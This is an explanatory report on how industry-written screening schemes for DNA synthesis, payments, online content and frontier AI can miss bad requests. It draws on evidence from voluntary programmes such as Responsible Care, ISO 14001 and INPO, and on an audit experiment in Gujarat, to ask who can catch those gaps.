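# Who catches the gaps in screening standards written by industry

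## What is an industry screening scheme, and what counts as a gap?

An industry screening scheme is a set of common checks that companies agree to run on customers, orders, payments or content. Companies that make DNA to order have such a scheme, card networks have run theirs for decades, and internet platforms share lists of material they have removed. The developers of the most capable AI models have begun to build something similar. In each case the industry wrote most of the rules itself, so it also decided, at least at first, who would check whether they worked.

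The DNA companies' scheme developed in the years after a newspaper investigation. In June 2006 James Randerson, science correspondent of the Guardian, ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA from a British mail-order supplier and had it delivered to a house in London. The fragment was 78 letters long, out of about 185,000 in the genome, and Randerson had it altered so that it could do no harm. The supplier had not run the order through software that compares sequences with the genomes of dangerous organisms, according to *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears* (Morton, 2006). It kept its strictest checks for large orders, and this was a small one. In The Register's *UK paper buys smallpox online* (2006), the supplier's chairman said the company would welcome any regulation it could follow while staying in business, but could not use the screening software then available on every order.

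The company checked the order afterwards, but the check did not flag the fragment. This surprised the security specialist who had helped the newspaper design the fragment, because he had intended an ordinary database comparison to detect it. The order therefore exposed two separate failures, since nobody had checked it at the time and the company's check would have missed the fragment anyway.

Three years later, in November 2009, five gene synthesis companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common screening protocol. The Guardian story was only one of the causes. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that some companies had been screening orders since the early 2000s, and that an earlier consortium, formed in the summer of 2006, had lapsed because it ran on volunteers'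 time. Its founders wanted to prevent misuse and to have a say in the regulation they expected.

### What the companies check

DNA synthesis companies make molecules from sequences that customers send in. The company can check the sequence, the customer, or both. A sequence of concern is a stretch of DNA or RNA that a screening rule requires the company to check before sale, usually because it comes from a regulated pathogen or toxin. Software flags possible matches, and a human expert decides whether to fill the order, ask the customer for more information, or refuse. Screening was still voluntary in the United States in June 2026, when Epstein and colleagues published their review.

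Card payments have a longer chain. A shop that takes cards normally contracts with an acquirer, the bank or processor that gives it access to the card network and answers to the network for the shop. The acquirer checks the shop before taking it on and watches for fraud and disputed payments afterwards. A council founded by the card brands writes separate rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), on how a business must protect the card details it handles.

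Internet platforms screen what their users upload. When one platform finds a prohibited image or video, it can compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, and pass that to other platforms, which can then recognise copies without receiving the file. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a shared database of hashes for terrorist material. Lantern, a programme against the sexual exploitation of children, shares signals that include hashes, web addresses and account details. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, companies shared 983,602 signals in 2025, of which 369,230 were hashes. A company that receives a signal must review it and may act only if it finds a breach of its own policies.

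For frontier AI, screening means checking both the customer's request and the product. Large developers publish frontier safety frameworks, in which each company states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards they trigger. They do less together. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit funded by large developers. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a US House subcommittee in June that it had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under a March 2025 agreement, described in the FMF's *FMF Information Sharing*, the members tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is more an exchange of warnings than a common check, so frontier AI only partly fits the definition, though it may soon fit better. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan by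 those three companies to set up their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027 at the latest.

### Four ways through

A prohibited order, payment or file can get through a scheme in four ways, and a remedy for one often does not fix the others.

Evasion means getting something prohibited past a check that the company applied as the scheme required. The supplier's second look in 2006 points to this weakness, because if the company had run the same comparison on the day, it would still have posted the fragment. Only a better check helps, since more members or stricter discipline among them would apply the same inadequate check more widely.

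Sometimes a member applies the check to only part of its business, or not at all, and schemes vary in how thoroughly they look for this. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a policy paper by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research body, reports that in 2022 a DNA company had to show it could screen before joining the IGSC, but nobody was required to test it again. After admission, the scheme relied on the company's word. Companies can also enrol in a scheme without being active in it. At the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 enrolled companies, of which 23 met its criteria for regular engagement and 15 had shared signals during the year. Some of the others were new and still setting up, so these figures don't show how many companies were neglecting the scheme.

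A non-member is a company in the same business that has not joined the scheme. The scheme's rules do not bind it, so a customer whom a member has refused can try it next. EBRC points out that a member may spend expensive staff time on a suspicious DNA order, only for the customer to buy the same thing from a company that does not screen. Some non-members do screen, however. Five German companies formed their own association in 2007 and later adopted a code of conduct that Epstein and colleagues judge very similar to the IGSC's protocol. Counting those firms as a gap in the IGSC's coverage would have overstated the risk.

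A free-rider is a company that enjoys the benefits of a scheme, such as reputation or lighter regulation, without bearing its costs. Both members and non-members can be free-riders. A DNA company that skips expert review saves money on every flagged order, while its customers and its government still trust the industry because other companies pay for expert review.

The remaining gap exists even when every company joins and complies. Some misuse looks harmless in any one company's records and can be detected only by combining records from several companies. The geneticist George Church recognised this in 2004, when he proposed a clearing house that would follow up a suspicious DNA order by looking for related orders at other vendors. In one case from Lantern's report, Meta passed on signals from a child abuse investigation, and the payments company Block used them to find and close 18 connected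 accounts. According to the report, the payments would have been difficult to recognise as linked to child abuse without those signals.

The best figures on how much pooling adds come from *Project Hertha*, a simulation of bank transfers that the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub ran with the Bank of England. The team built artificial records for 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks and planted 2,000 money-laundering schemes in them. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts. When they could also use risk scores from the payment system, which handles transfers between all the banks, they found 49%. For laundering patterns absent from the models' training data, the figure rose from 33% to 41%. The simulated criminals behaved as experts imagined they would, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, about half the illicit accounts escaped even with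 pooling, so most of those that banks missed when working alone were missed for other reasons.

### Misses and false alarms

A false negative is a bad request that a check lets through, and a false positive is a legitimate one that it flags. With a given tool, a company that wants fewer of one has to accept more of the other. In Hertha, when the payment system's model flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of them were innocent. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of those it flagged were innocent.

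Someone has to review each of those flags, and companies differ in how much review they will pay for. Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues (2024), in *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, ran the same sequences through four DNA screening tools. The results agreed almost perfectly for one group of viruses but conflicted on 11% of the sequences for one regulated bacterium, partly because the regulations are unclear about which of its genes count. Some providers want few flags, to save on review, while others accept more review to lower the risk. Two companies can therefore both follow a protocol faithfully and still stop different orders.

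False positives are eventually discovered when a reviewer clears them or a customer complains, but false negatives leave no such trace. A scheme's catch rate is the number of bad requests it stopped divided by all the bad requests it received, so a scheme that reports only what it blocked has published only the numerator. A scheme that blocked a thousand orders could have let through 50 bad ones or 5,000. A rise in the number of blocked orders could mean better checks or more attempts.

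Companies participating in the Tech Coalition's Lantern program reported action against 164,575 accounts from 2023 to 2025. Only 31,504 of those were in 2025, even though the number of actively engaged companies nearly doubled that year. These totals are not enough to tell whether offenders moved elsewhere, the signals got worse, or companies counted differently. Companies report outcomes voluntarily, and the Tech Coalition warns that changes from year to year partly reflect how they process signals and track results. It also says that its counts by type of harm do not measure how common each harm is.

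### Coverage, and an invented example

Coverage is the share of a market that is screened, and it varies with whether one counts sales, companies or attempts at misuse. Attempts matter most for safety, but schemes tend to publish figures for sales and companies because those are fairly easy to count.

Suppose a hundred bad requests arrive in a market where the members of a scheme hold an 80% share. Members catch 90% of the bad requests they receive, and non-members catch none.

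| Where the 100 bad requests go | Reach members | Stopped | Get past members | Go to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In line with market share | 80 | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Half to members, half to non-members | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The scheme stops 72 of the 100 requests in the first row but only 45 in the second, although its market share and catch rate are the same in both. Coverage measured by sales overstates protection whenever people with something to hide prefer companies that do not screen. In the second row, a perfect check at every member would stop 5 more requests, while getting non-members to apply the existing check would stop 45 more.

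The example overstates how well screening works by letting each person try only once. If everyone refused by a member went on to a non-member, the 72 stopped requests would only be delayed. But the example also leaves out some protection, since real non-members may screen too, and not every wrongdoer knows which companies do.

The 80% figure is realistic. In the IGSC's founding announcement, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the five companies said they had about that share of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The figure measures capacity for only one product, synthetic genes. Randerson had bought a short fragment, which belonged to a different and much larger part of the DNA market, so the scheme might not have covered his order even if every gene maker had joined.

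### Who could find a gap

The company itself is the obvious candidate to catch a gap, because it holds its own records and can rerun old orders, as the supplier did in 2006. However, it has little reason to publicise a miss. A consortium can look for patterns across its members if they share their data, but it can't see companies that never joined.

An outside tester is someone the company does not control who has permission to test its checks. Because the tester knows how many bad requests went in, they can work out the catch rate, which can't be calculated from a count of blocked orders alone. A regulator can demand records and, where the law allows, oversee both members and non-members.

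Journalists can investigate screening without an invitation, and they began doing so early with DNA suppliers. Months before the Guardian's purchase, *Your bioweapon is in the mail* (2005) reported on a New Scientist survey of 16 companies, some of which made almost no checks. Randerson wrote in May 2006 that some suppliers had safeguards and others did not, in a letter that the biologist Endy (2006) preserved in *May 2006 correspondance between James Randerson and Drew Endy*. A journalist usually gets one result from one supplier, which proves that a gap exists but does not measure it. Such reporting also has a downside. Endy told Morton that the Guardian's article was irresponsible because it made another stunt slightly more likely, though Bradley Smith, of the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Biosecurity, thought it was not necessarily inappropriate to try to stimulate debate.

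That leaves the victim, and here the industries differ greatly. A cardholder who sees a strange charge will usually call the bank, so the card industry learns of many of its misses through complaints. A customer who has bought dangerous DNA has no reason to complain. Any victim would be harmed later, and investigators would still have to trace the harm back to an order.

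## Do members of voluntary industry programmes behave better than non-members?

Members do not reliably behave better than non-members. Members of the US chemical industry's programme cut their pollution no faster than other companies, and perhaps more slowly. Plants that joined an environmental standard with outside audits seem to have obeyed the law somewhat more often than plants that did not. Researchers can make these comparisons because US plants have to report their pollution whether or not they belong to a programme. Nobody has comparable figures for the dangerous orders or payments that companies let through, so the best evidence on membership comes from fields other than screening.

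### Why a company might join and do little

Each company gains from its industry's reputation for safety whether or not it helped to earn it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups need sanctions to make their members contribute to shared benefits of this kind. Suppose a precaution costs one company £1 million a year and saves an industry of ten equal companies £3 million in lost sales and new regulation. The company that pays gets back only £300,000, so nobody pays, although all ten would be better off if everyone did.

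Olson allowed for an exception. A company that accounts for half the industry gets back £1.5 million, so it will pay even if the others don't. King and Lenox give DuPont as an example in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). DuPont had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that joining made sense even if smaller firms did nothing.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) treats a voluntary programme as a club to explain why a company would join instead of taking the same precautions on its own. Members must meet the club's standards, and in return they can use its label. Outsiders can't easily see how a company runs its plants, so they rely on the label. One member's use of it takes nothing from the others, but the club can withhold it from non-members. If every company joins, the label no longer distinguishes any of them.

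A valuable label also attracts free-riders. Badly run companies may gain the most from joining, and a programme that cannot turn them away will attract them. Economists call this adverse selection. Moral hazard arises after joining, when members that nobody checks adopt the code on paper but don't carry it out. King and Lenox add that a common code can act as a "smoke screen" by making companies look alike, which protects the worst of them. After an accident, a member can point to the code as proof that it followed normal practice.

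Other scholars expected programmes to work without formal penalties. Executives might shame laggards at meetings, members might come to share new values, and good methods might spread from the best companies to the rest.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care was a good test of that hope, because it relied on almost nothing else. The main US chemical trade association created it in October 1989, after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

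The association required all its members to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The code on pollution called for continuing reductions but set no amount, so a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, a process this report calls self-attestation. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

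King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same line of business. Companies whose plants emitted more than expected were more likely to be members, and so were companies in dirtier lines of business. Large and well-known companies also joined more often, as Olson's exception would predict.

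Members then improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. A stricter analysis, which allowed for fixed differences between companies, found no significant effect in either direction, but it was a weak test because most members had joined at the start and only the few that joined or left later could affect the result. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the industry association could have cited a large improvement that its programme may have done nothing to cause.

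Another difficulty is that companies chose whether to join, and the behaviour of those that did may have been changing differently anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for this in a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Companies join as a whole, so they could use the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether it would be a member. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might push Dow to join without directly changing what its Louisiana plant emits. The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant.

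One study found that membership in a voluntary programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside it. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of that decline.

That number should be treated with some caution. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger that covered fewer plants, found an increase in pollution only in some versions of the analysis, and no average reduction in any. Before adjustment, members' air pollution relative to plant size fell faster, by 11.8% a year against 2.6% for non-members. The case against the programme therefore depends on how researchers adjust for differences between the plants. It is fairly safe to conclude that nobody has shown a benefit from membership in those years, but much less safe to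 conclude that it did harm.

Both studies cover a period when members mostly assessed their own compliance. The industry replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had since replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

### ISO 14001 and the value of an audit

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To qualify, a plant reviews its environmental practices, makes someone responsible for them and plans how to correct problems. A plant may declare its own compliance, but the organisation strongly encourages certification by an outside auditor, which the plant must renew every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. The standard does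 not require a plant to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer rules.

Potoski and Prakash compared 151 certified US plants with about 3,560 uncertified ones, using government records of how long each was in breach of air pollution law in 2000 and 2001. They adjusted for earlier compliance, inspections, size and the factors that lead plants to seek certification. They estimated that certification reduced the share of time a plant spent in breach by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

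Most of that benefit comes from the adjustment. In the paper's simple averages, certified plants were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Even those averages are doubtful, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, which can't be right if 96% of the plants averaged 12.5%. The paper counts a plant as certified if it had joined by December 2001, so some of the breaches may have happened before the plant joined.

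Plants that had been in breach throughout 1995 and 1996 were among the least likely to seek certification, which fits the idea that audits discourage the worst companies from joining. But plants with perfect records were also among the least likely, and those in between were the most likely. Potoski and Prakash suspect that the audits explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care, but they did not test this. Researchers also tested the two programmes differently. US air pollution law mostly governs equipment and reporting, so a plant can obey it and still emit a lot. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Prakash and Potoski later found that certified plants also polluted less on average.

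Favourable findings about these programmes are sometimes disputed. A 1999 study credited 33/50, a voluntary programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, with large cuts in the chemicals it targeted. According to Innes and Sam (2008), a 2007 reanalysis argued that the effect disappears after accounting for changes over time unrelated to the programme.

### The nuclear operators' institute

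The most admired example of industry self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). US nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits it with much of the improvement in nuclear safety that followed.

INPO inspects each plant with a team of its own staff and experienced staff from other operators. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describe the inspections as intrusive and based on performance. The teams look for excellence, a higher standard than obeying the regulations. Operators help write the standards, but INPO has the final say. After an inspection, INPO takes its findings to the company's chief executive and asks for action.

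These assessments normally stay inside the industry, so a poor one hurts a chief executive's standing among peers more than it hurts the company's public image. But INPO can escalate to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

Operators also have a financial stake in each other's safety, because the US Price-Anderson Act makes them share the cost of a serious accident at any plant. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If that is right, plants have little choice but to join, but this is the judgement of one strongly opinionated commentator.

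King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, explain that INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not because there were few operators, regulation limited competition between them, and the federal regulator could punish anyone who ignored INPO. This worked even though the regulator was imperfect. In the 1990s, the watchdog group POGO complained that the regulator had yet to verify 389 important safety improvements that operators said they had made.

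INPO had no non-members to compare its members with, which weakens the case for it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in their draft that it is hard to tell what a programme achieved when almost every company in an industry joins at once. Reactors may have become safer because of INPO, tougher regulation, or what every operator learned from Three Mile Island. INPO is therefore better evidence of how a strong scheme can work than of how much difference one makes. Some people propose copying INPO for AI, but that may be hard. In the subtitle of *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, a Stanford presentation on INPO's history, Ellis (2015) asked why it works and why nobody can replicate it.

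### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside audit helps only if the auditor tells the truth. The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Gujarat already required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit, by an auditor the plant chose and paid. The regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

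The study covered 473 plants, and the researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
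- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

At plants under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

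Pollution also fell at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations when the researchers measured it again about six months after the last audits. This is a modest drop compared with the spread between plants, but the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had good reason to, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

All the plants under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other, because rechecks do little if a plant can still hire a lenient auditor next year, and higher pay does little if nobody checks the work. They also warn that the results may not hold in other industries or countries. The experiment shows how to make checking honest, but the audits were compulsory, so it doesn't show whether a voluntary scheme would adopt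 such a system.

### What this predicts for screening

King and Lenox suggest that a scheme needs sanctions, and that well-informed outsiders should impose them. Andrew King later made a similar case in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* He wrote that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

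The evidence is strongest for independent checking, because Gujarat is the only case here in which researchers assigned the treatment at random. The evidence for sanctions rests mainly on the contrast between Responsible Care and INPO, which differed in many other ways. Every favourable case also had a credible regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed INPO, the Gujarat auditors reported to a body that could close a plant, and the ISO 14001 plants were subject to US air pollution law. Potoski and Prakash explicitly do not claim that the standard would work if the law were weaker.

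Publicity may have some of the effect of a sanction. According to The Society Pages, Sharkey and Bromley studied thousands of public companies and found that a company was more likely to cut its emissions when more of its peers had environmental ratings. The size of the effect depended on competition and on how closely regulators watched the industry.

These results apply only partly to DNA screening. A pollution programme that improves its average member reduces pollution, but a screening programme that does the same may achieve little, because a buyer refused by one company can try the weakest member or a non-member. The nuclear case is no guide to the problem of non-members, because there were none.

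The other obstacle is measurement. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care had failed only because US law made plants report their emissions, and they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. DNA companies have no such record of the dangerous orders they miss, so outside tests would have to measure this, as the engineers' visits measured pollution in Gujarat. The Gujarat finding that seems most likely to hold for screening is that a tester whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to go easy on it.

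## How do gene synthesis companies screen orders, and how much of the market do they cover?

Members of the IGSC compare every gene order with a database of dangerous pathogens, check the customer, and have a person review anything suspicious. They say they hold about 80% of the market, which may be roughly right by sales. But they make up fewer than one in five of the companies that sell gene-length DNA, and nobody knows how many of the others screen.

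### What members agree to do

The five founding companies set out their protocol in the 2009 IGSC announcement. Each company would compare the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens that the consortium would develop, and with at least one large public databank of genetic sequences. Each would also check who the customer was and whether national guidelines allowed that customer to receive the order. The companies would keep order, customer and screening records for at least eight years, because investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker without them. They reserved the right to refuse any order and to notify the authorities, but did not promise to report every suspicious order.

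Members adopted a third version in September 2024, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a review of the law in this field (Berman, 2026). The database now combines official control lists from the United States, the European Union and the Australia Group, in which 42 countries coordinate their export controls. If a flagged order still looks hazardous after human review, the company must confirm that the customer belongs to a recognised laboratory, university or other research institution. Companies also check customers against sanctions lists.

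The consortium had 23 members in 2022 and 36 by the time of Berman's review. Some of them make benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's laboratory. A company that earns more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis can become a voting member. Smaller companies, non-profits and academic institutions can join without a vote, so the larger companies control the rules. Anyone can follow the protocol without joining.

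According to Berman, the consortium has no formal way to make a company follow the protocol once it has passed the admission test. It relies instead on members' concern for their reputations and on pressure from other members, much as the chemical industry did in Responsible Care. Outside tests have since found that some members do not screen consistently.

### What the 80% measures

The members' claimed share has stayed at 80% while the membership has grown from five companies to 36, but what the figure measures has changed. The founders claimed 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. In the same week, European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) put their share at 80% of the synthetic DNA market, which would include short fragments as well as genes. Berman's review also puts the members' share at about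 80% of the global market.

Capacity is what a company could make and market share is what it sells, so the two can differ a lot. The founders' announcement gave no calculation for either. It seems more likely that people have kept repeating an old estimate than that new members have joined at just the rate needed to keep the share constant. In 2022, EBRC attributed the figure to the IGSC itself and said the true percentage of synthetic DNA that companies screen was unknown. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, more cautiously says the members have a majority of capacity.

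IGSC members appear to make up a much smaller share of companies than of sales. There are roughly 200 providers of gene-length DNA, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper that staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. If all 36 IGSC members are among them, they make up about 18% of the total. They could still have 80% of sales if the average member sold about 18 times as much as the average non-member, which is plausible for a consortium that the five largest suppliers founded.

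The largest counts come from the Global DNA Synthesis Map, which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva foundation, launched in December 2025. IBBIS's page on the map, in a March 2026 copy kept by Longterm Wiki, gives a total of more than 700 companies in 81 countries, including resellers and makers of benchtop machines. A reseller may pass its orders to a manufacturer that screens, so the number of independent sources of DNA may be lower. *From DNA Synthesis to Vaccines* (Shaw, 2025) reported at the launch that the map had data on more than 1,000 companies in 81 countries, so the total depends on who counts as a supplier.

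*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found public evidence of screening at only 69 of the 700 companies. The true share is at least that 10% or so, because a company can screen without advertising it. IBBIS also estimates that more than 500 of the companies need to screen to be sure of complying with local policy. Few countries have official guidance on screening, but many require a licence to export material from listed pathogens. A company that does not check its orders can't know when it needs a licence.

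### Why some companies do not screen

Screening brings a shared benefit of the kind Olson described, so a company has little reason of its own to pay for it. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, and most companies see the risk as small. IFP cites an estimate that compulsory screening in the UK would make a pandemic less likely and so bring society £3.50 for every £1 spent, but most of that benefit would not go to the companies. Any such estimate depends heavily on how likely one thinks an attack is.

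Comparing sequences costs little. AEI lists three free tools, and the IFP paper argues that no provider in 2026 can credibly call this part of screening too expensive. Checking customers costs more, because someone has to look up a buyer's publications, employer and sanctions status, and often write back with questions. In a study IFP reports, this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so a human check would cost between 7% and 20% of a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted one less than 2%.

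Cheaper checks should persuade some companies to screen, but a company that expects no benefit may still refuse to pay $1.18. Competitors that screen little or not at all can offer lower prices, faster delivery and less paperwork, as Zakaria and colleagues point out. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) adds that a careful company may lose customers who dislike being questioned. A law would impose the same costs on competitors, which helps explain why many companies that already screen want governments to make screening compulsory.

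Zakaria and colleagues think that when companies don't screen, it is usually because their country has no policy on the subject, the rules are unclear, or the cost is too high for a small firm. Customers can also influence how a company screens. IFP spoke to a German provider that had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants, which at the time required recipients to buy from companies that screen.

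### Nobody has an official list of dangerous sequences

A company that wants to screen has to decide what to look for, because governments mostly list organisms and toxins rather than the sequences customers order. Many genes in a dangerous bacterium do routine work and have close equivalents in harmless species, and scientists understand others too poorly to judge them. Official guidance often leaves the decision to the company, as *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026) notes.

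Without a standard, a company that screens cautiously loses legitimate customers, while a permissive one risks a penalty if the government later disagrees with its decisions. Beal and Alexanian argue that this gives even responsible companies a reason to oppose strict enforcement until a standard exists. In 2006, a US advisory board asked the government to clarify which genetic material its export controls covered. Almost 20 years later, Beal and Alexanian knew of no government effort in the United States, the UK or the EU to build a database of controlled sequences.

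The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC) is an attempt to supply one. It brings together DNA companies, makers of screening software, scientists and policymakers, and it grew out of the IGSC working group behind the four-tool comparison by Wheeler and colleagues. Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, describe its first results. They ran 1.1 million sequences through four screening tools and sorted them by a simple rule:

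- If at least one tool flagged a sequence and none cleared it, they classed it as one to flag.
- If at least two tools cleared it and none flagged it, they classed it as safe.
- If some tools flagged it and others cleared it, they classed it as disputed.
- They put the remainder, for which there was too little evidence, in an optional category.

The tools returned a clear result for 80.5% of the sequences and conflicting results for 4.4%. These figures overstate agreement on the sequences that matter most, because the collection included many harmless relatives of dangerous organisms, which are easy to clear. For sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, 52.8% of results were clear and 8.5% conflicted.

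Members then spent 11 months proposing, discussing and voting on rules to settle the disputes. They concentrated on viruses that could cause a human pandemic and left most bacteria and fungi for later. The number of disputed sequences fell by 44.3% for controlled viruses and by 10.7% overall, and the makers of the four tools updated their software to match. Agreement gives a regulator a definite benchmark to test companies against, although Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that all four tools could agree on a wrong classification.

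Screening software performs well on clear cases. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a blind test by the US standards institute NIST, every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences that NIST had classed as dangerous. But a company can still use a good tool badly, or approve an order that the tool flagged. In early 2025, EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* reported that providers had no means of measuring how well their own screening worked.

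Through the SBRC, companies that sell DNA also help decide which DNA needs a check. Beal and Alexanian, who helped run the consortium, see this as an advantage because security officials find it easy to call a sequence dangerous and hard to call one safe, whereas companies have a strong incentive to identify the safe ones. The same incentive could make the list of sequences to check too short, so a lot depends on the scientists and officials who review it. Members have to support each risk assessment with published science.

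Funding is another weakness. Manifund's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)*, an appeal for donations, reported that the consortium had more than 30 member organisations, including the IGSC and the Frontier Model Forum. The consortium collected over $100,000 a year in fees and had a grant from Sentinel Bio, but its funds would last only until the end of 2026. It was asking for between $162,500 and $539,800 for 2027, which is very little for a standard that, by the consortium's account, regulators were already building into their own standards.

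### How much coverage is enough?

Many experts, including Berman, think that one careless supplier can undo the screening done by all the others. Beal and Alexanian conclude that every company has to screen its orders.

The IFP paper reaches a different conclusion, using a model developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande in 2025. The model follows one bad actor through a chain of steps, each with its own probability. The actor may give up, or police may intervene, before any order. Otherwise the actor chooses a company, and gets the DNA if that company does not screen or its screening fails. A company that catches the order may report it. An actor who is refused but not arrested or discouraged can try again.

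They found that screening by only a few companies achieves almost nothing, and that going from 10% to 20% coverage hardly helps. Once coverage passes 50–60%, the benefit rises quickly. At 80%, their recommended target, a substantial fraction of bad actors give up or get caught, provided that the checks work and buyers can't tell which companies screen. They stress that 80% is not a sharp threshold and that some risk remains even at 90%.

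A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, explains this result. Suppose a buyer picks companies at random, and companies that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders. Let c be the share of companies that screen, and s the chance that a refusal ends the attempt because the buyer is arrested or gives up. Each try succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9c, and the buyer is refused and tries again with probability 0.9c(1 − s). Summed over all tries, the buyer's chance of eventually succeeding is (1 − 0.9c) / (1 − 0.9c(1 − s)).

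| Share of companies that screen | Buyer's chance of success if half of refusals end the attempt | Buyer's chance of success if a tenth of refusals end the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% |
| 90% | 32% | 70% |

In the middle column, raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the buyer's chance of success by 5 percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 90% lowers it by 12. Extra coverage helps more when coverage is already high, because a buyer who tries again will probably meet another company that screens. But if at least one company doesn't screen, a buyer who knows which one it is, or who can keep trying after every refusal, will eventually succeed whatever the coverage. The weakest-link view is therefore correct for these buyers.

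So the disagreement is mostly about what happens after a refusal and how much buyers know, and there is little evidence on either. The simple calculation also lacks the sudden improvement at 50–60% coverage that appears in the Sentinel Bio model. That improvement may occur because deterrence and the chance of arrest vary with coverage in the model.

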